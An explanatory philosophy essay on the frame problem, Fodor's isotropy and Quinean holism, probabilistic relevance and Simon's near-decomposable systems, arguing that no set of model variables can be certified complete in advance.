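# Isotropy, holism and whether what is relevant can be bounded in advance

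## From a robot's beliefs to the question of relevance

The relevance problem is how a reasoner, or someone building a model, can know which considerations bear on a question. It came to the philosophy of mind and the theory of knowledge from computer science. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor did most to make it famous. From the early 1980s he argued that nobody can list the relevant considerations in advance, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other, a property he called isotropy. He thought that much of human thinking would therefore resist explanation as computation. Engineers who try to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe have a related worry, since such a proof covers only what its description of the world includes. The debate goes back to the frame problem, a small puzzle in logic from 1969.

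### The technical frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, ran into the puzzle while writing a proof about a telephone call. They wanted to deduce, from stated facts alone, that a person who looks up a number and then dials it ends up in conversation. The deduction failed because nothing in their premises guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. They could add that as a premise, but a longer story would need many more like it.

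The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler case, with two actions and one rule for the effect of each:

- after Paint(x, c), object x has colour c;
- after Move(x, p), object x has position p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone can see that A is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden. The painting rule gives A's colour just after the painting, and neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour. A deduction can use only what the premises contain, so it cannot establish that A is still blue after the move.

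The obvious repair is to write down the missing facts, such as that an object keeps its colour when somebody moves it and keeps its position when somebody paints it. Logicians call such statements frame axioms. But M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and since most actions leave most properties alone, almost every pair needs its own axiom. If there are 50 actions and 200 properties, and each action changes three properties, then 150 rules describe all the changes and 9,850 frame axioms state what stays the same. A blanket rule such as "whatever is blue stays blue" would replace many of these axioms, but as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), it is false if the robot can paint things red.

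The technical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. McCarthy defined it in much the same way in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), also with moving and painting blocks in mind.

Default reasoning largely solved the technical frame problem. Reasoners assume that a property persists unless there is evidence that it changed, a rule of thumb called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so it cannot express this rule. If we learn that someone moving an object dropped it into a vat of paint, we have to withdraw the conclusion that it kept its color. Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions, and in 1980 Raymond Reiter wrote the inertia rule as a "frame default". Six years later, in *Default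 Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott tested logics of this kind on a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. By default, live people stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded, but here one of these defaults has to fail. As Lormand (1998) explains in *Frame Problem*, nothing in the logic favors the reading in which Fred dies over the one in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait. Repairs took years. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* describes how Reiter's rule remained under suspicion until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers (programs that search for a way to make a formula true) vindicated it and put it to practical use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

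Reiter also proposed a solution within classical logic, in 1991. It uses one axiom per property, stating that the property holds after an action exactly when either the action brought it about or the property already held and the action did not end it. That makes N axioms, where the frame axioms came to nearly M × N. But the word "exactly" means that whoever writes the axiom has to assume they know every possible cause of that kind of change. Lormand calls assumptions of this sort hugely and implausibly bold. The assumption is acceptable for blocks on a table, but it is a strong one for a robot moving freely around a kitchen.

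### What Dennett and Fodor made of it

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can revise them when it acts, so that they stay roughly true to the world. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs the robot should re-evaluate once it has begun a course of action.

Fodor's example is a robot that has to phone Mary. It looks up her number, then checks it again because anything it does might in principle have changed the facts it relies on. Each check is another action that can raise the same doubt, so the robot never makes the call. Dialling does change some things, such as whether the robot's own line is free, and the robot needs to recheck those without rechecking facts that dialling doesn't affect, such as Mary's number and the date. A programmer can mark the number as safe, but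 philosophers ask what general knowledge the programmer uses to do so, and whether anyone could put that knowledge into the machine.

In Dennett's version, the robot R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room where a time bomb will soon go off. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon as well. R1 had stored that fact but did not infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is trying to prove something about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore, when its bomb explodes.

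Dennett gives a good argument that this problem is different from the old problem of induction, which concerns what past experience entitles anyone to expect of the future. Suppose R1D1 knew all the probabilities perfectly, including those of the wheels making a noise (0.7864), of there being no live elephants in the room (0.999996), and of the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves (0.997). Induction could offer nothing more, yet the robot would still have to pick out the one figure that matters before time ran out. Dennett called this "a new, deep epistemological problem", and apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term.

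Fodor went further and dropped action from the problem altogether. A reasoner has to accommodate any new information, whether or not its own actions produced it. By 1987 Fodor was calling the frame problem "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference", a phrase that Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote against him in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. An inference is nondemonstrative when its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A doctor makes one when inferring measles from a rash, and so does a physicist when inferring a law from a run of measurements. No further fact can matter in a valid deduction, because the premises already guarantee the conclusion, but some further fact may always overturn the conclusion of a nondemonstrative inference, and the reasoner would like to know where to look for it.

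Dennett retells a comic example from McCarthy. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't exclude one either. If bridges are then excluded, he suggests a helicopter. If he is given the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars. He is a nuisance, but he has made no deductive error. Everyone else solves the puzzle by assuming that other things are equal. They don't say which things, because the purpose of that assumption is to avoid having to list them.

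### Updating, cost and knowing

By this stage one name covered several different problems, which later philosophers have distinguished. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot that stores its beliefs as sentences takes a teacup out of a cupboard.

The robot now has to update its beliefs. It must delete the sentence about the cup's location, which is now false, but it can keep the one about the room temperature. If a spoon was lying in the cup, the spoon has moved too, although the robot never touched it. The updating problem is to determine which beliefs a change affects. It is the problem closest to the one McCarthy and Hayes worked on, but they asked how to write the effects down, while the updating problem is about how to work them out.

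Checking everything a robot believes also takes time. A simple robot can go through all its sentences after each movement, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have to go through an enormous number every time it turned a motor. Computer scientists call a task tractable if a machine can carry it out within realistic limits of time and memory as the task grows. A single pass through a list does fairly well by this standard, since twice as many beliefs take twice as long. But facts often matter only in combination (the cup has moved, and the spoon was in the cup), and n beliefs form 2ⁿ possible combinations. Thirty beliefs already give more than a billion. So a reasoner needs a way to find what is relevant within those limits or, as Fodor put it, to know when to stop thinking.

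A robot that consulted only the first ten sentences in its memory would be very fast, but it would forget the spoon. Suppose instead that it uses a shortcut that finds the spoon and a few dozen other affected facts in a fraction of a second. How could the robot, or its designer, establish that it has revised everything that needed revising? This is the relevance problem. More computing power would make the robot faster, but it would help with relevance only if somebody could already say what the computer should look for. The problem also arises without robots or beliefs in the form of sentences. Anyone who decides which variables go into a model faces it, even with unlimited time and paper.

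Fodor thought these difficulties shrink for a process that is informationally encapsulated, meaning that it can draw only on a fixed store of information, whatever else the system knows. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines are equal in length, but one has ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that splay outwards. The finned line looks longer even to a viewer who has measured both and is convinced they are equal, because the visual system makes no use of that belief. In *Modularity of mind*, a summary of his 1983 book, Fodor held that perception in general works this way, computationally isolated from much of what the perceiver knows. He thought forming a considered belief is different, because a person can bring in anything they know, including the measurements.

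An encapsulated process searches only a small store of information, which removes most of the work of finding what is relevant. But this restriction does not ensure that the store contains the right information. In the illusion, the ruler's reading is clearly relevant to the length of a line, yet vision does not use it. Early AI programs that succeeded in chess and in toy worlds of blocks also worked from a fixed set of possibly relevant facts. The set was adequate because people had built or chosen the world to fit it.

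### Hayes's complaint

Hayes disliked what philosophers had made of his frame problem. Fodor had written that it was too important to leave to the hackers, and Hayes replied in 1987 that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Drew McDermott, of the Yale shooting story, also protested, and Lormand reports that both men thought the philosophers' issues had no connection with the original problem.

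This seems right as a point about the name. The technical frame problem concerns economy of notation, and it has solutions. A philosopher who says the frame problem remains unsolved, meaning that nobody knows how people find what is relevant, is talking about a different problem. Sperber and Wilson call Fodor's formulation the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all and doubt that the problem is well posed, but they still think the concerns behind it are worth addressing. Lormand takes up these concerns on the grounds that a computational account of human thought has to meet the philosophers' challenges, wherever they came from.

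Another reason, closer to Hayes's own work, is that the solutions to the technical problem assume somebody has already settled what is relevant. The inertia rule keeps a property fixed unless there is evidence of change, and only evidence that someone has represented can count. Dennett traces R1's accident to an early proposal for avoiding frame axioms, which was to assume that an action changes only what its definition explicitly changes. Pulling the wagon is defined as moving the wagon, but no rule covers the bomb on it, so R1 validly infers that the bomb stays in the room, a fatal mistake. Later logics handle such indirect effects well, provided that they contain a rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it. That rule is easy to write, but only for someone who has already thought about what else might be on the wagon.

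## What isotropy and holism mean

A designer who can't think of everything that might be on the wagon could still decide that only facts about rooms, wagons, batteries and bombs will ever matter, and search those thoroughly. Fodor thought that no such limit is safe for the kind of reasoning scientists do. In the last part of *The Modularity of Mind*, he described two features of that reasoning, isotropy and the Quinean property, which is named after the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Many writers call both "holism", which makes it hard to see which one an argument depends on.

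### Algae and the stars

An inference is isotropic if any fact the reasoner knows could, in principle, turn out to be relevant to it. Fodor's example is that botany constrains astronomy, provided somebody can think of a way to connect them. For instance, tree rings from 774 and 775 contain unusually large amounts of radioactive carbon, which astronomers take as evidence that a burst of high-energy particles hit the Earth, most likely from the Sun. To date the burst this way, they have to know some botany, namely that a tree takes its carbon from the air and adds one ring a year.

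An inference has the Quinean property if its verdict depends on features of the whole belief system, such as simplicity. Fodor imagines two astrophysical theories that make the same predictions about algae and about everything else anyone can think of testing. Scientists may still have better reason to accept one of them, because it is simpler or fits more easily with what they already believe. Nobody can tell how well a theory fits with the rest of science by examining the theory alone.

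Fodor thought the two properties were closely related, but a procedure can be isotropic without having the Quinean property. Imagine a detective's computer that stores every fact the detective knows, along with many rules of the form "if this, then that". It identifies a culprit as soon as some chain of rules leads from the stored facts to that person. This procedure is isotropic because any fact might start a chain, including the time of high tide or the price of lamp oil. It lacks the Quinean property because a chain of twelve far-fetched rules counts for as much as a single obvious one, and once a chain is complete the detective's other beliefs make no difference.

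The opposite case is harder to build. Suppose an academy accepts an astronomical theory whenever it fits the telescope data and keeps the total number of basic laws across all the sciences at a hundred or fewer. That total is a feature of the whole belief system, so the academy's rule has the Quinean property. Yet the academy could replace every law of botany with its opposite and still judge the theory the same way, so the content of botany is not evidence for or against the theory. The example doesn't fully separate the two properties, since a new law of botany would raise the total, and in that thin sense botany still matters.

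Fodor defined both properties for science and then ascribed them to ordinary thinking. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) described scientific discovery as everyday higher thought "writ large", and admitted that both were deeply mysterious. *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition* disputes the comparison, arguing that Fodor conflated several distinct claims about the holism of science when he drew conclusions about the mind. The definitions and what follows about evidence don't depend on the comparison.

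### Duhem and Quine

Both properties rest on confirmation holism, the view that evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis only together with other beliefs. According to *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990), the French physicist Pierre Duhem announced this view for physics in 1894, about twelve years before he set it out at length in a book.

One of Duhem's cases is an experiment on the speed of light. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny particles. Together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels these particles, this implied that light travels about a third faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. François Arago thought that this refuted the particle theory, but Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that it showed only that some assumption behind the prediction was wrong,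 which might have been one about forces. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

Suppose a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply an observation O. If O doesn't occur, at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we can't determine which by logic alone.

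This can be a practical difficulty as well as a logical one, because discrepancies that look much alike can require changes to different beliefs. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, compares two planets that strayed from the paths astronomers had calculated using Newton's laws. In the case of Uranus, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position. Leverrier tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit was turning slightly too fast, and proposed another planet near the Sun, called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at about 41 seconds of arc per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. It was explained by a new theory of gravity, Einstein's general theory of relativity,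 which replaced Newton's in 1915 and gives about 43 seconds, within Newcomb's margin of error.

Duhem restricted his claim to physics. He thought a physiologist who cuts a nerve to see which movements stop is testing an idea much more directly. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, dropped the restriction. He pictured all human knowledge, from geography to logic, as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an observation conflicts with the fabric, people can repair it in many places. They can keep any statement if they change enough elsewhere (by pleading hallucination, for instance), and they may have to revise any statement, even a law of logic. "The unit of empirical significance is the whole of science," he wrote. A later version of the paper credits Duhem in a footnote. The paper's closing pages mention conservatism and the quest for simplicity among the things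 that guide which repair people choose, and Fodor built his Quinean property from these.

Gillies thinks Quine went too far. Adams and Leverrier used a large group of assumptions to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but the fact that bees collect nectar to make honey was not among them, so they were testing much less than the whole of science. This seems right, and it counts against Quine's slogan. But it doesn't count against isotropy, which allows most facts to play no part in any particular test. An opponent of isotropy would have to show that facts about bees could never bear on the orbit of a planet, whatever else astronomers came to know. Quine himself accepted that some facts play no part in practice. He expected someone who walked down Elm Street and saw no brick houses to give up the belief that there were brick houses there and leave physics alone.

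According to *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem and Quine also left two problems mixed together. The first is that scientists may not know which of their beliefs to give up after a failed prediction, as with Foucault's experiment. The second is that several theories may fit all the evidence equally well, as Fodor's two astrophysical theories do. Scientists can choose between those theories only by looking at something other than their predictions, so the Quinean property matters even to a reasoner who has somehow gathered every relevant fact.

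### Range of questions and changes of meaning

Isotropy is different from the ability to think about many subjects. For Fodor, a system is domain-specific if it can answer only a narrow range of questions, and encapsulated if it can consult only limited information in answering them. A murder inquiry asks only who did it, but it is isotropic because the detectives may use anything they know. Someone who answers every question off the top of their head covers an enormous range of subjects but consults very little, so their answers are not isotropic. Restricting an AI system to one task therefore does not by itself restrict what is relevant to doing that task well.

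Holism about meaning is also a separate doctrine. It holds that a word's meaning depends on its place in a person's whole system of beliefs, so any change of belief slightly alters the meaning of every word. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, gives the example of "polio". On this view, its meaning changes for him when he learns what causes the disease, and again when he learns that his Aunt Sally had it as a girl. He rejects the doctrine and points out that one can accept holism about evidence without accepting holism about meaning.

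One argument connecting them relies on the verification theory of meaning, which identifies the meaning of a statement with the method of confirming it. If people can confirm statements only in groups, then a single statement has no method of its own and so, on this theory, no meaning of its own. Someone who rejects the verification theory can accept the claim about confirmation without accepting the conclusion about meaning. "Aunt Sally had polio" can then be evidence about an outbreak in her town without any change in what "polio" means.

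### Relevance as a change in probability

Probability theory gives "bears on" an exact meaning. Let H be a hypothesis, E a possible piece of evidence, and K the background, meaning everything else the reasoner takes for granted. E bears on H given K when

P(H | E, K) ≠ P(H | K).

The left side is the probability of H for someone who knows both E and K, and the right side is its probability for someone who knows only K. If the two are equal, E is irrelevant to H given K.

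McClamrock has an example in which the brand of coffee he is drinking affects how he votes. A friend has served him brand X. All decent people are boycotting brand X, so the friend is not a decent person, and McClamrock should not let the friend talk him into voting Republican. Some invented numbers show how the definition applies. Suppose he starts out 80% confident that the friend is decent. He thinks that 10% of decent people would serve brand X despite the boycott, and that 50% of other people would. Then

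P(decent | brand X) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

Seeing the coffee jar has cut his confidence from 80% to 44%. If there were no boycott, and both kinds of people were equally likely to serve brand X, seeing it would leave his confidence at 80%. The coffee and the friend are the same in both cases, so relevance here is a relation between the evidence, the hypothesis and the background.

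Relevance in this sense is also symmetric, so if E bears on H, then H bears on E. On a fixed background, and as long as neither E nor H has probability zero, P(H | E) / P(H) and P(E | H) / P(E) both equal P(E and H) / (P(E) × P(H)). This symmetry links Quine's picture to Fodor's. Quine was mostly concerned with how far the effects of one observation might spread through a person's beliefs, and Fodor with how far away the evidence for one belief might lie. On the probabilistic definition, these are the same connections followed in opposite directions.

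Under this definition, E is relevant even if it changes the probability of H only from 80% to 80.0001%, although hardly anyone would alter a decision because of such a change. The definition also takes the vocabulary for describing E and H as given, an assumption that the philosopher Nelson Goodman challenged with invented predicates.

### What could matter and what does

The coffee example makes it tempting to say that everything is relevant to everything. That sentence has two readings:

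- for any E and H, there is some background on which E bears on H;
- on the background we actually have, every E bears on every H.

The first reading in the list, possible relevance, is almost trivially true. Suppose two statements could both be true and could both be false, such as "this coffee is brand X" and "it will rain in Lima on Friday", and the background includes the claim that either both are true or neither is. Anyone who accepts that claim, and was not already certain about the rain, can find out whether it will rain by checking the coffee's brand. This works for nearly any pair of statements, but it proves little because nobody has a reason to believe the linking claim. Isotropy is more interesting because the links people actually discover, such as the boycott or the carbon in tree rings, are reasonable to believe and often come from subjects nobody had thought to check.

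The actual-relevance reading is far stronger, and nothing in Fodor's examples supports it. Without a boycott, the coffee has no bearing on the vote. Learning that bees collect nectar would not have changed anyone's estimate of the orbit of Uranus in 1846. Inferring actual relevance from possible relevance is like inferring that every lottery ticket wins because any ticket might. Isotropy requires only possible relevance, provided that a sensible person could come to hold the background beliefs that make the link.

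Real people can also miss a link that they already have the information to see. A voter might know about the boycott and know who bought the coffee, but never put the two together. The coffee is still relevant by the definition, because the definition describes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out the consequences of K. The voter would still have to discover the link. Fodor said that botany constrains astronomy if someone can think of a way to connect them. That connection could be a new fact about the world or a consequence of known facts that nobody had worked out.

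### Analogy

Fodor regarded analogy as isotropy in its purest form. His examples come from the history of science. Physicists modelled electric current on flowing water and the atom on the solar system. Biologists used the behaviour of markets to describe natural selection, and psychologists then used natural selection to describe how rewards shape an animal's behaviour. In each case, scientists applied knowledge of one subject to another that people had assumed was unrelated.

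Under the definition, an analogy changes the background. Facts about plumbing have no bearing on wires for someone who sees no similarity between them. Once the background includes the idea that current behaves like water in a pipe, the fact that a wide pipe carries more water than a narrow one at the same pressure becomes a reason to expect, correctly, that a thick wire will carry more current than a thin one at the same voltage. But current does not run out of a cut wire the way water runs out of a cut pipe, so the physicist also has to find out where the analogy stops, and can't learn that from facts about plumbing.

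A list of relevant subjects drawn up before the analogy would reasonably have left out plumbing. An encapsulated process cannot draw such an analogy if the information it needs lies outside its store. Fodor complained that cognitive science, with its specialised routines for separate domains, had missed the mind's "passion for the analogical". His examples are good evidence that distant subjects can bear on each other, but they are successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show how often a randomly chosen pair of subjects would yield anything useful.

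### Two light switches

Checking candidates one at a time can fail to reveal what is relevant. For example, let X and Y be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and let Z be 1 when X and Y differ and 0 when they match. Many staircase lights are wired this way, with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the light.

The pair (X, Y) has four equally likely values: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Z is 1 in two of them, so P(Z = 1) = 1/2. Someone who learns that X = 1 is left with (1,0) and (1,1), and since Z is 1 in only one of these, the probability is still 1/2. The same happens if X = 0. So X is irrelevant to Z on this background, and by the same reasoning so is Y. But now suppose that the background includes the fact that Y = 0. Then

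P(Z = 1 | Y = 0) = 1/2, while P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) = 1.

Once Y is known, X determines whether the light is on. Someone who compared each switch's position separately with a record of when the light was on would find no association for either, and might conclude that the switches did not affect the light.

Checking pairs would solve this case, but the example extends to any number of bits. Let Z be the parity of n fair, independent bits, meaning that Z is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows fewer than n of the bits can only guess at Z, because the unknown bits are equally likely to make the total odd or even. With 20 bits, an investigator could test every single bit, every pair and every triple, 1,350 tests in all, without finding any effect. All 1,048,574 groups that contain at least one bit but not all 20 are uninformative about Z, and only the full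 set determines it. If the investigator's list of candidates leaves out even one bit, everything on the list looks irrelevant, even when taken together.

So candidates that show no effect when checked singly or in small groups may still be relevant. Parity is an extreme case, and it hides each bit's relevance completely only when the bits are exactly fair. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, then in the two-bit version learning that X = 1 lowers the probability of Z = 1 from 0.48 to 0.4, which a modest number of observations would reveal. Most things that matter in everyday life have detectable effects like this on their own, so it is sensible to check factors one at a time. But these effects can become very small when many factors interact. With ten such bits, learning any one of them leaves the probability of an odd total within about a quarter of a millionth of 1/2, and an investigator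 would need trillions of observations to detect the difference.

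## The argument that no set of variables can be certified as complete

In the example of the twenty bits, the number of bits was given. Investigators rarely know at the start how many things matter to a question. After finding several, they still have to ask whether there are more. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor gave a reason for thinking that nobody can settle this in advance.

He thought scientists share a conviction, partly about the world and partly about their own ignorance. Everything belongs to one causal system, and they don't know how its connections are arranged. They therefore have to be ready to change their minds about what is relevant whenever their theories change. For someone choosing the variables of a model, the argument runs as follows:

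1. The world is a connected causal system, so a change in one part of it can make a difference to any other part.
2. People do not fully know how the connections run.
3. A judgment that something is irrelevant to a question therefore rests on theories about the connections.
4. People may have to revise those theories, and a judgment of irrelevance may fall with the theory behind it.
5. To certify a set of variables in advance as complete, someone would have to rule out, before learning more, that anything outside the set will change the conclusion.
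6. So nobody can certify a set of variables in advance as complete.

The first four steps follow Fodor closely, and the last two apply them to models. "In advance" means a priori, without evidence about the case at hand. None of the steps depends on whether ordinary thought resembles science.

### The phases of Venus

Fodor knew that people had tried to fix in advance what could count as evidence, and his main example is from astronomy. Late in 1610 Galileo watched Venus through a telescope as it went from a nearly full disc to a half disc and then a crescent. In Ptolemy's system, the standard Earth-centred one, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so its sunlit side would face mostly away from us and it could never look nearly full. According to some historians, Fodor reports, followers of Aristotle replied that only the movements of heavenly bodies could count for or against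 the theory. The shape of a planet's bright part is not a movement, so this rule made Galileo's observation irrelevant in advance. Fodor thought this was special pleading, of the kind people resort to when a theory they cherish is in trouble. He thought linguists of his own day did the same when they accepted only native speakers' intuitions as evidence about grammar and so dismissed psychologists' experiments.

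Not every defender of the old astronomy took this line, and Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed the phases within months. The phases also counted only against Ptolemy's arrangement, and fit equally well with Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. But the case shows how relevance depends on theory. The phases indicate Venus's position only if Venus shines by reflected sunlight. If it glowed by its own light, it would look like a full disc from every side, so its shape would not indicate where it was. Anyone who thought that planets glow therefore had a reason to ignore their shapes until they gave up that theory.

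### Which beliefs to recheck

Fodor also made three claims about the robot that must decide which beliefs to recheck after it acts. Suppose the robot is about to drill into the kitchen wall to put up a shelf its owner wants.

Fodor begins by claiming that no fixed set of beliefs is the right one to recheck for every action. Drilling is a reason to recheck whether the worktop is clean, but watering the plants is not. The right set also depends on the circumstances, since drilling at three in the morning is a reason to recheck whether the neighbours are asleep.

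He also observed that a new belief does not come with a list of the old beliefs it affects. The robot may already know that a gas pipe runs 60 millimetres behind the plaster when it learns that its drill bit is 80 millimetres long. Nothing in the new fact mentions the pipe, so the robot, like the voter who never connected the coffee with the boycott, may fail to connect the two facts and drill anyway.

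Finally, Fodor denied that any local property of a belief, such as its recency or generality, identifies the beliefs affected. Recency doesn't, because the robot may have learned about the gas pipe years ago or this morning. Generality doesn't either, since astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, but eventually gave it up because of a discrepancy in Mercury's. Nor does shared vocabulary, because a description of the job as "putting up a shelf" does not mention gas.

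A designer could accept the claim about fixed sets and write a separate list for each action, but then each list would have to be complete. The designer could also attach the missing labels, with rules such as "before drilling, look for pipes and cables". This is good practice, but like the rule about things on wagons, it covers only the connections that somebody has already thought of. The claim about marks is the boldest. Fodor showed that a few candidates fail, which leaves open whether some mark nobody has thought of would succeed. By his own argument, he could not certify his list of marks as complete. It is still reasonable to believe him, because the examples easily defeat each mark that people have proposed, but this is ordinary evidence rather than proof.

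### Rooms with thick walls

The premise that the world is a connected causal system looks like the easiest to attack, because most things seem to make no difference to most others. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called this the "empty world hypothesis". He thought a tolerable description of reality needs to include only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions.

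His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Its rooms have thick walls, which insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles within any one room are almost equally warm, though one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

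Simon describes the building with a table of coefficients that give the rate of heat flow between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. In his made-up table, the coefficient is 100 for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, 1 or 2 for cubicles on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. He calls a system like this nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts behave almost independently over a short time and, over a long time, depend on one another only through some aggregate, here the average temperature of a room. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, we can describe the building as well with three thermometers, one per room, as with eight, one per cubicle.

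The two time scales can differ greatly. Suppose two rooms of two cubicles each, all in a row, have coefficients of 100 inside each room and 2 through the wall between them. A temperature difference between the rooms then takes about a hundred times as long to halve as a difference within one room.

Simon thought that systems of this kind are common in nature and society. Chemical bonds within a molecule are stronger than the forces between molecules, and employees deal more with their own department than with others. The price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and on some broad averages. But he made an exception for consumers, whose spending has strong links to most industries.

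This does not refute the premise, since the rooms are connected and a heater in one will eventually warm them all. Simon shows only that a connection can be ignored for a certain time and to a certain accuracy. Someone can probably predict a cubicle's temperature an hour from now, to within a degree, without considering the other rooms, but would have to include them to predict its temperature next week.

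To use the licence, a person also has to know which connections are weak. In the example, Simon wrote the table himself and stipulated that nothing gets through the outside walls. An engineer in a real building would have to measure the coefficients, and could do so only for cubicles on the plan. A boiler in a cellar that nobody drew would have no row in the table. Stipulating perfect outside walls amounts to claiming that the table is complete, and someone would have to find out whether that was true.

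Simon had a related doubt about his own evidence, which was that scientists may know only an unrepresentative sample of complex systems, because those that do not divide neatly into parts might escape our observation and understanding. He left open whether we can understand the world because it divides neatly into parts, or whether it only appears to because we miss whatever does not. But he thought the first was at least half the truth, because complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable parts.

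Weak links are also safe to ignore only if small causes have small effects. That holds for heat flow, where half the temperature difference produces half the flow. But as Understanding Society's *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out, small initial differences in non-linear systems can lead to large differences later. A disturbance of a billionth of a degree that doubles every minute will exceed one degree after thirty minutes. Even without such growth, heat leaking through a wall may raise the temperature by the tenth of a degree needed to set off the sprinklers.

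### Whether the universe is connected

*Contra Isotropy* (2002), a doctoral thesis from the University of Chicago, rejects the picture of the universe as one connected causal system. To understand what people say, listeners must select the right background assumptions from everything they believe, and Fodor's holism implies that no theory could explain how they do this. The thesis traces this holism to the picture of a connected universe. It argues that the picture conflicts with ordinary intuitions about relevance and with the successful methods that individuals and scientists use to decide what is relevant. It concludes that a theory of understanding is possible in principle.

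The appeal to practice is good evidence that leaving things out usually does no harm, but weaker evidence about how the universe is arranged. An astronomer can safely ignore bees whether they have no influence on planets or an influence far too small to measure, so the astronomer's success doesn't show which is true.

Giving up the premise wouldn't make certification possible. Even if the universe consisted of separate compartments with no influence passing between them, someone who wanted to certify a set of variables would still have to know which compartment each thing is in. For example, according to relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so a star that exploded yesterday a thousand light years away can't affect anything on Earth today. Newton's physics has no such boundary, because gravity acts instantly at any distance. Physicists learned about the boundary from a theory,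 in 1905, and believe in it because of the evidence for that theory.

So the argument doesn't need its opening premise, only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out in advance a connection from something outside the set. Evidence doesn't have to follow causal connections anyway. Water in a pipe has no effect on the current in a wire across the room, yet physicists learned about one from the other.

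### Testing a theory in pieces

The idea that relevance shifts as theories change owes much to confirmation holism, and several philosophers think holists exaggerate. In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, the philosopher of science Clark Glymour observes that scientists often credit or blame only part of a theory for a result. He thinks the theory's structure explains at least part of how they assign credit and blame.

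His method, bootstrap testing, uses measurements and parts of a theory to calculate the quantities in one hypothesis, then checks whether the hypothesis holds for them. The test counts only if different measurements could have contradicted the hypothesis. Take the gas law PV = kT, where P, V and T are the pressure, volume and absolute temperature of a sample of gas, and k is an unknown constant. Suppose the sample fills 2 litres at 300 kelvin and a pressure of 100 kilopascals. If the law is true, k = 100 × 2 / 300 ≈ 0.667. The investigator then squeezes the gas into 1 litre and warms it to 330 kelvin. The law implies a pressure of 0.667 × 330 / 1, or about 220 kilopascals. A reading of 220 would support the law, and a reading of 250 would count against it. The calculation doesn't depend on what gases are made of, so the result doesn't support the theory that they consist of molecules, and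 it doesn't test science as a whole.

Glymour also objected to Fodor. Astrophysicists, he wrote, never cite facts about plants except as a joke. The tree rings that date the burst of 774 are a counterexample, but he is right about nearly all of astrophysics. He thought that people learn to close subjects off from one another and can reopen them when they discover a conflict. Fodor answered that he had never supposed anyone goes through their beliefs one at a time, and how people could do without such a survey is a question about feasibility. Glymour's boundaries matter to the argument about completeness because they are learned and open to revision, which is close to what Fodor's premises require.

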